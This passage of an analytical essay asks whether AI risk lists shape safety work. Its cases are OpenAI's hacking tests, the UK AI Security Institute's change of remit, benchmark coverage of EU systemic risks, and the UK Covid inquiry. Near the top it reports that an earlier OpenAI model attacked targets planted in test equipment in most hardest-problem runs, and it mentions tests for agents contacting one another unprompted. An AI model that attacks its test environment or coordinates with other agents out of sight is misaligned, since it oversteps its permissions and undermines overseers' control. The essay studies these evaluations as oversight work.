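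The incident also led to at least one new test. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second target in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI is also developing tests of whether AI agents contact one another without being asked, also based on what it saw in the incident.

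The framework probably affected which safeguards OpenAI applied and how widely. A list entry that only named "cyberattacks" would not have specified that a model still in development needed protection. But a company that had just had such an incident, and then found that its next model was much better at hacking, might have done much the same without a framework.

### The UK AI Security Institute

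In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The journalist Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute's original aims had included tackling the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the possible loss of control over a superintelligent system. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that the institute would emphasise chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because work on those was going on elsewhere.

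Kyle's account supports the view that risk lists follow priorities. In a statement published by UK Parliament, he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted him as saying that the team's work "won't change". Others saw a real change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was deeply concerned, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original.

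One new team, on criminal misuse, does match the new list. The institute set it up to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. But the government announced the team and the institute's new name together, so the match can't show that the list led to the team. Ministers wanted more work on crime and national security, and changed both the institute's description and its organisation to get it.

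Loss of control would be a better test, because it was among the original aims but not among the examples in Kyle's letter. If lists influence which work is done, work on loss of control should have shrunk relative to work on crime and cyberattacks. Checking this would require counting the institute's staff and published tests on each risk before and after February 2025, not just reading ministers' statements.

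### Which risks do the tests cover?

Another approach is to compare a list with the work being done, as Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did for the European code in *Bench-2-CoP*. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that bear on systemic risk. The researchers reviewed five large developers' public documents to find which benchmarks the companies used, chose five of these, and added the newer Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total.

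There were too many questions to label by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597, and Prandi and colleagues compared three language models' labels with theirs. The best model, which then labelled the whole set, had an agreement score of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

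The code doesn't match capabilities and tendencies to its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues matched them using their own judgement. The last column below counts only the questions about the capability closest to each risk.

| Risk in the code | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the closest capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
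| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such threats) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (hacking) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight) |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping, and that the other three systemic risks are badly neglected. The first conclusion has little bearing on manipulation, because nearly all of the 171,846 questions counted towards that risk are about factual accuracy or social bias. Many come from a general-knowledge exam in which any wrong answer can count as a false statement. If only the capability closest to manipulation is counted, the share of questions for that risk falls from 88.2% to 0.3%. The figure for loss of control is just as sensitive to what is counted, since 813 of its 844 questions concern a model's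 fit with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. The 1,353 questions about lawlessness are counted twice, once towards weapons and once towards cyber offence.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because the six left out SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, and the confidential tests that companies commission from outside evaluators. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the confidential tests and reply that evidence the public can't see does little for accountability. That is a fair point about compliance, but a study of what companies work on has to count private tests too.

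Even a perfect count would not show that the code had failed to change anyone's work, because the study came out only a month after the code's final version appeared in July 2025 and used benchmarks that researchers had built earlier, mostly for other purposes. The mismatch does show that the public tests in common use were not developed around these four risks. Prandi and colleagues suggest that methodological convenience and older worries about bias and misinformation explain the pattern, which is what we would expect if the second view is right. Their figures are most useful as a baseline for a later count.

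A newer project, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), can't serve as that later count, although it sorts 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks. The team used the MIT AI Risk Repository to link each benchmark to a harm and each harm to one of the four risks. They searched for the benchmarks that gave the clearest evidence on each risk, so good coverage in the dashboard doesn't show that the field as a whole covers those risks well. The dashboard is still a small example of a list shaping work, since its makers organised theirs around the four headings.

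### Laws, papers and grants

The MIT team's collection of governance documents allows a similar comparison for laws. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that shows these documents, reported incidents and the risks in the catalogue under the same 24 subdomains. A user who picks disinformation, for example, can see the risks researchers have described, the incidents reported and what governments have done.

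Michaels and colleagues leave readers to draw the connections themselves. They warn that each incident has only one category even if it involves several risks, and that the documents come disproportionately from the United States. Gaps between the number of laws and the number of incidents are also hard to interpret. If a risk has 200 laws and five incidents, lawmakers may have overreacted, or the laws may be working. Lawmakers may have neglected a risk with five laws and 200 incidents, or older laws on fraud or discrimination may already apply to it.

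Counts of safety papers or grants have a related weakness, because the result depends on the unit counted, such as papers or dollars. In an invented example, one laboratory spends $5 million on a trial of whether AI helps novices with biology, and ten groups spend $50,000 each on testing chatbots for bias. If each project produces one paper, biology has one of the 11 papers but 91% of the money. A researcher who wanted to show that safety work ignored a list, or followed it closely, could often choose a unit that supported that conclusion.

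### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

The best-documented case of a risk list affecting preparation comes from outside AI. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) presented the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs. After the inquiry took more than 200 witness statements and heard from 68 witnesses on the country's preparations, she concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

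From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. The assessments grouped similar risks and represented each group with one "reasonable worst case scenario". Infectious disease had two such scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for any other new disease.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
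|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The figures for the second scenario came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that caused far fewer deaths than an influenza pandemic could. No entry described a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. Officials assumed that the influenza scenario would cover every kind of pandemic, so they saw no need to prepare separately for any other kind.

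The two scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario assumed mass illness, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The other assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario therefore included nationwide contact tracing, and Hallett found that when Covid-19 arrived, Britain had no system for testing, tracing and isolating that it could expand.

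This is strong evidence that a list can steer preparation, but the same inquiry found entries that led to very little preparation. Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments repeatedly mentioned a national plan for dealing with SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed. In Northern Ireland, a health department register listed the risk that inadequate planning might leave the health service unable to cope with an emergency. The department took too little action, and the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources. Even influenza, which was at the top of the list for 15 years, had a strategy dating from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when it first faced the Covid-19 pandemic.

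Hallett gives many other reasons for the failure. Specialists throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and she accepts that it still is. Advisers suffered from groupthink and ministers didn't question them enough. Responsibility for planning was spread over a complex set of institutions, health and care services were already near capacity, and poor health left many people vulnerable. Some of the problems with the assessments were also well known. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, asked in 2013 and twice in 2014 for more attention to prevention, and told the inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

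Hallett concludes that SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and she rejects the argument from several government bodies and witnesses that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19. But her report can't show how much of the damage a different risk assessment would have prevented, because she was judging one country's decisions after the event and had no similar country with a better list for comparison.

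### Was it the form or the contents?

In most of these cases, the content of the list changed. OpenAI removed an entry, Google DeepMind added one, and the British government changed which risks it emphasised. If work changed as a result, that shows the choice of risks matters, but not that presenting the same risks in a different format would have led to different work.

The hacking threshold comes closer to showing that a risk list can change safety work, because its effect depended on the duty attached to the entry. OpenAI lists manipulation without thresholds, and comparing the two entries suggests that thresholds lead to more work. An equally possible explanation is that companies write thresholds for the risks they already know how to test.

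The best evidence about format comes from pandemic planning. One format rule, that each group of risks gets a single scenario, made it easy to overlook the gap between 200 deaths and 750,000. A 2010 review of the response to swine flu had already raised the concern that people could read such scenarios as predictions. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that officials write a range of scenarios for each risk. Katharine Hammond, who had run the unit that produced the assessments, told Hallett that writing several scenarios for each pandemic risk would have needed more staff time than her unit had.

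A different scenario could have closed the same gap without any change of format. If the single scenario had been an unknown respiratory virus instead of influenza, planners might have asked how to slow its spread. A range of scenarios might also have failed, since a committee convinced that influenza was the main danger could have filled the range with mild, moderate and severe influenza. The single-scenario format made the mistake easier, but the mistake also required a shared belief about influenza. The list changed after the disaster, when the 2022 assessment used more generic pandemic scenarios.

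### A study that could separate them

An experiment would have to vary the form and the contents independently and then measure real work. Suppose a funder is about to invite proposals for AI safety research. It sends every research group the same file of evidence on eight risks, but a random draw decides which of four summaries goes on top. Half the groups get a flat list and half get pathway models. Within each half, some summaries include harmful manipulation and others leave it out. The funder then counts the proposals about manipulation. Here is one possible result, with invented figures:

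| Summary | Manipulation included | Manipulation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 14% of proposals | 6% |
| Pathway models | 12% | 8% |

In this example, including the risk raises its average share from 7% to 13%, so contents matter. Form also matters, because omitting the risk lowers its share by eight percentage points in the flat list but only four in the pathway models. The drop may be smaller in the pathway models because people who follow a pathway think of neighbouring risks for themselves. The average share is 10% for both formats, so comparing only those averages would hide this difference.

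A four-point gap would be hard to detect. With 100 proposals in each of the four cells, chance alone would typically move it by about six points in either direction. To reduce that to 1.5 points, the funder would need 16 times as many proposals, or 6,400 in total, and few funders receive that many.

A change in the kind of work people propose would be easier to detect. Pathway models should prompt more proposals for interventions later in the chain, such as code review or training grid operators. If these made up 30% of proposals from groups with the flat list and 50% from groups with the pathway models, 200 proposals per condition would be plenty. The gap would be about four times the difference chance alone would typically produce.

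Researchers could also wait for a regulator to change the form of a list without changing its contents. Suppose the European Commission split cyber offence into attacks on infrastructure and attacks on businesses, and kept the same duties. If companies' published cyber tests then rose from 20 a year to 32, while tests for biological risks rose from 20 to 26, the split might account for six of the 12 extra cyber tests. That conclusion would be reasonable only if the two kinds of test had been growing at the same pace before the split, and if nothing like the Hugging Face incident had happened in the meantime. To compare the earlier growth, the researchers would need counts starting several years before the change.
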